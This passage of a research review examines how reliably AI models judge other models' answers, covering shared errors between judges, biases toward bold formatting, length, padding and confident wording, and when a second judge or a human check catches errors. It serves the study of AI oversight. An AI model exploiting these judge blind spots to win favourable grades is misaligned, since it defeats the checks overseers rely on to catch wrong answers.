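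Judges with a different design can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. When a decision model called Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the ordinary AI judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to an ordinary judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the cut-offs were chosen using the human labels.

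Some of these shared errors may reflect a difference in standards. On six of the seven sets of graded ratings, Jev and all the ordinary judges gave lower scores on average than the human raters. If the raters followed an unwritten convention of marking generously, every judge that wasn't given it would score too low compared with the raters.

Voting also adds little when the judges are already accurate. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave small models the correct answer and asked them whether a student model's solution matched it. Single judges were about 89% accurate, and juries of three added only 0.06%.

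### Which surface cues people and AI judges share

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six AI judges with human voters on 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions. They modelled each AI judge's underlying score for an answer as

AI score = β × human score + γ · x,

where x lists features of the answer. A positive γ means that the AI judge values a feature more than people with the same overall opinion would suggest, and a negative γ means that it values the feature less. All six judges gave more weight than people to bold text, and less to length and to creative, engaging writing. On technical questions, the differences were not statistically significant, though the sample was smaller.

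Like Bharadwaj and colleagues' measure of miscalibration, this method can't detect a cue that people and AI judges overvalue equally. The data are also observational, so an apparent effect of length could come from something else that long answers tend to contain.

Human raters and AI judges both appear to rely on formatting, with AI judges giving it too much weight. Chatbot Arena's voters slightly favour bold text and lists, and the AI judges favoured bold text more than the voters did. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people chose an answer with markdown formatting over plain prose 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges did so 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure comes from two annotators and 30 pairs, which is too little data to tell whether they preferred formatting at all.

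Whether AI judges or human raters value **length** more evidently depends on the questions and on who is voting. AI judges valued it less than Chatbot Arena's voters did, though they didn't necessarily dislike it. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found the opposite for academic advice on Reddit, where GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal comments and users tended to prefer concise, informal ones.

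Deliberately padding answers is a cleaner test of verbosity bias. The jury audit by Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless string of text to answers. Its measure of the bias fell from 0.547 for the weakest Qwen3 judge to about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. The stronger judges still showed some bias, and they changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

People seem not to be swayed by padding when they can compare two versions of an answer directly. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), groups of three computer science graduates compared original answers with versions that were wordier or had a different emotional tone. Their average ratings stayed within 0.3 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. Hurried raters who see two unrelated answers have a harder task.

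Confident wording affects AI judges even when they are given the correct answer for reference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their original form, but only 73.7% when they were hedged. It also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged, so hedging made it harsher overall. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged.

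Nine people who did a version of the same task were 87.3% accurate on the original answers and 87.0% accurate on the hedged ones. But they too had the correct answer for comparison, unlike the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, who marked fewer errors in assertive answers. Confidence is therefore probably a shared cue when people have nothing to check an answer against, but one they can ignore when they have the correct answer.

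AI models and people differ more clearly on other preferences. Wedgwood and colleagues compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with people on about 27,000 pairs of answers. All three models favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable steps, while people leaned towards answers that accepted uncertainty. Claude and GPT-5.1 were also more favourable to refusals of harmful requests. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an older experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that AI models favoured AI-written text. Research assistants chose human-written product descriptions about twice as often as AI-written ones, but preferred GPT-4's versions of scientific abstracts.

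Most of these studies measure which answers people prefer, not how often they miss errors. A person who dislikes heavy formatting may still miss a false claim in a heavily formatted answer. As with reward models, human spot checks are most likely to help where people give a cue less weight than the AI judge does.

### When a second judge adds information

Suppose a first judge has accepted a set of answers, 10% of which are wrong. A second judge adds information only if it accepts the correct answers in this set more often than the wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, 5.5% of the answers that pass both judges are wrong. If it accepts 95% of both, the share of wrong answers stays at 10%.

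To find out which case applies, a developer has to sample answers that the first judge accepted, check independently which are wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones the second judge rejects. Neither judge's overall accuracy provides this information. The sample should come from the model that the judges will oversee. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and warn that errors may be more correlated when judges assess another model's writing. If the developer also trains the model on the judges' verdicts, they need to repeat the count, since training may favour the wrong answers that both judges accept.

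Disagreement between similar judges can still be useful. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had two AI judges mark answers to riddles from many cultures. Where the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, human annotators also disagreed 27% of the time, more than eight times as often as where the judges agreed. Sending those cases to people is a sensible use of a second judge. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors and were too lenient with the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5, so looking only at cases where the judges disagreed would have missed these answers.

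A second judge is more likely to catch such errors if it is more accurate than the first or has information the first lacks. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two mass-mean probes had both accepted. It ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time. The models' logistic probes, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did so 90% of the time. Combining both models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone.

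If an AI judge marks answers from memory, giving it a source passage or a set of program tests may help more than adding a judge from another company. A person can also be a useful second judge, even if they are no more accurate than the AI overall. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, raters caught more of the AI's mistakes when they had not seen its reasoning and verdicts, so a human check is probably most informative when the person judges before seeing them.
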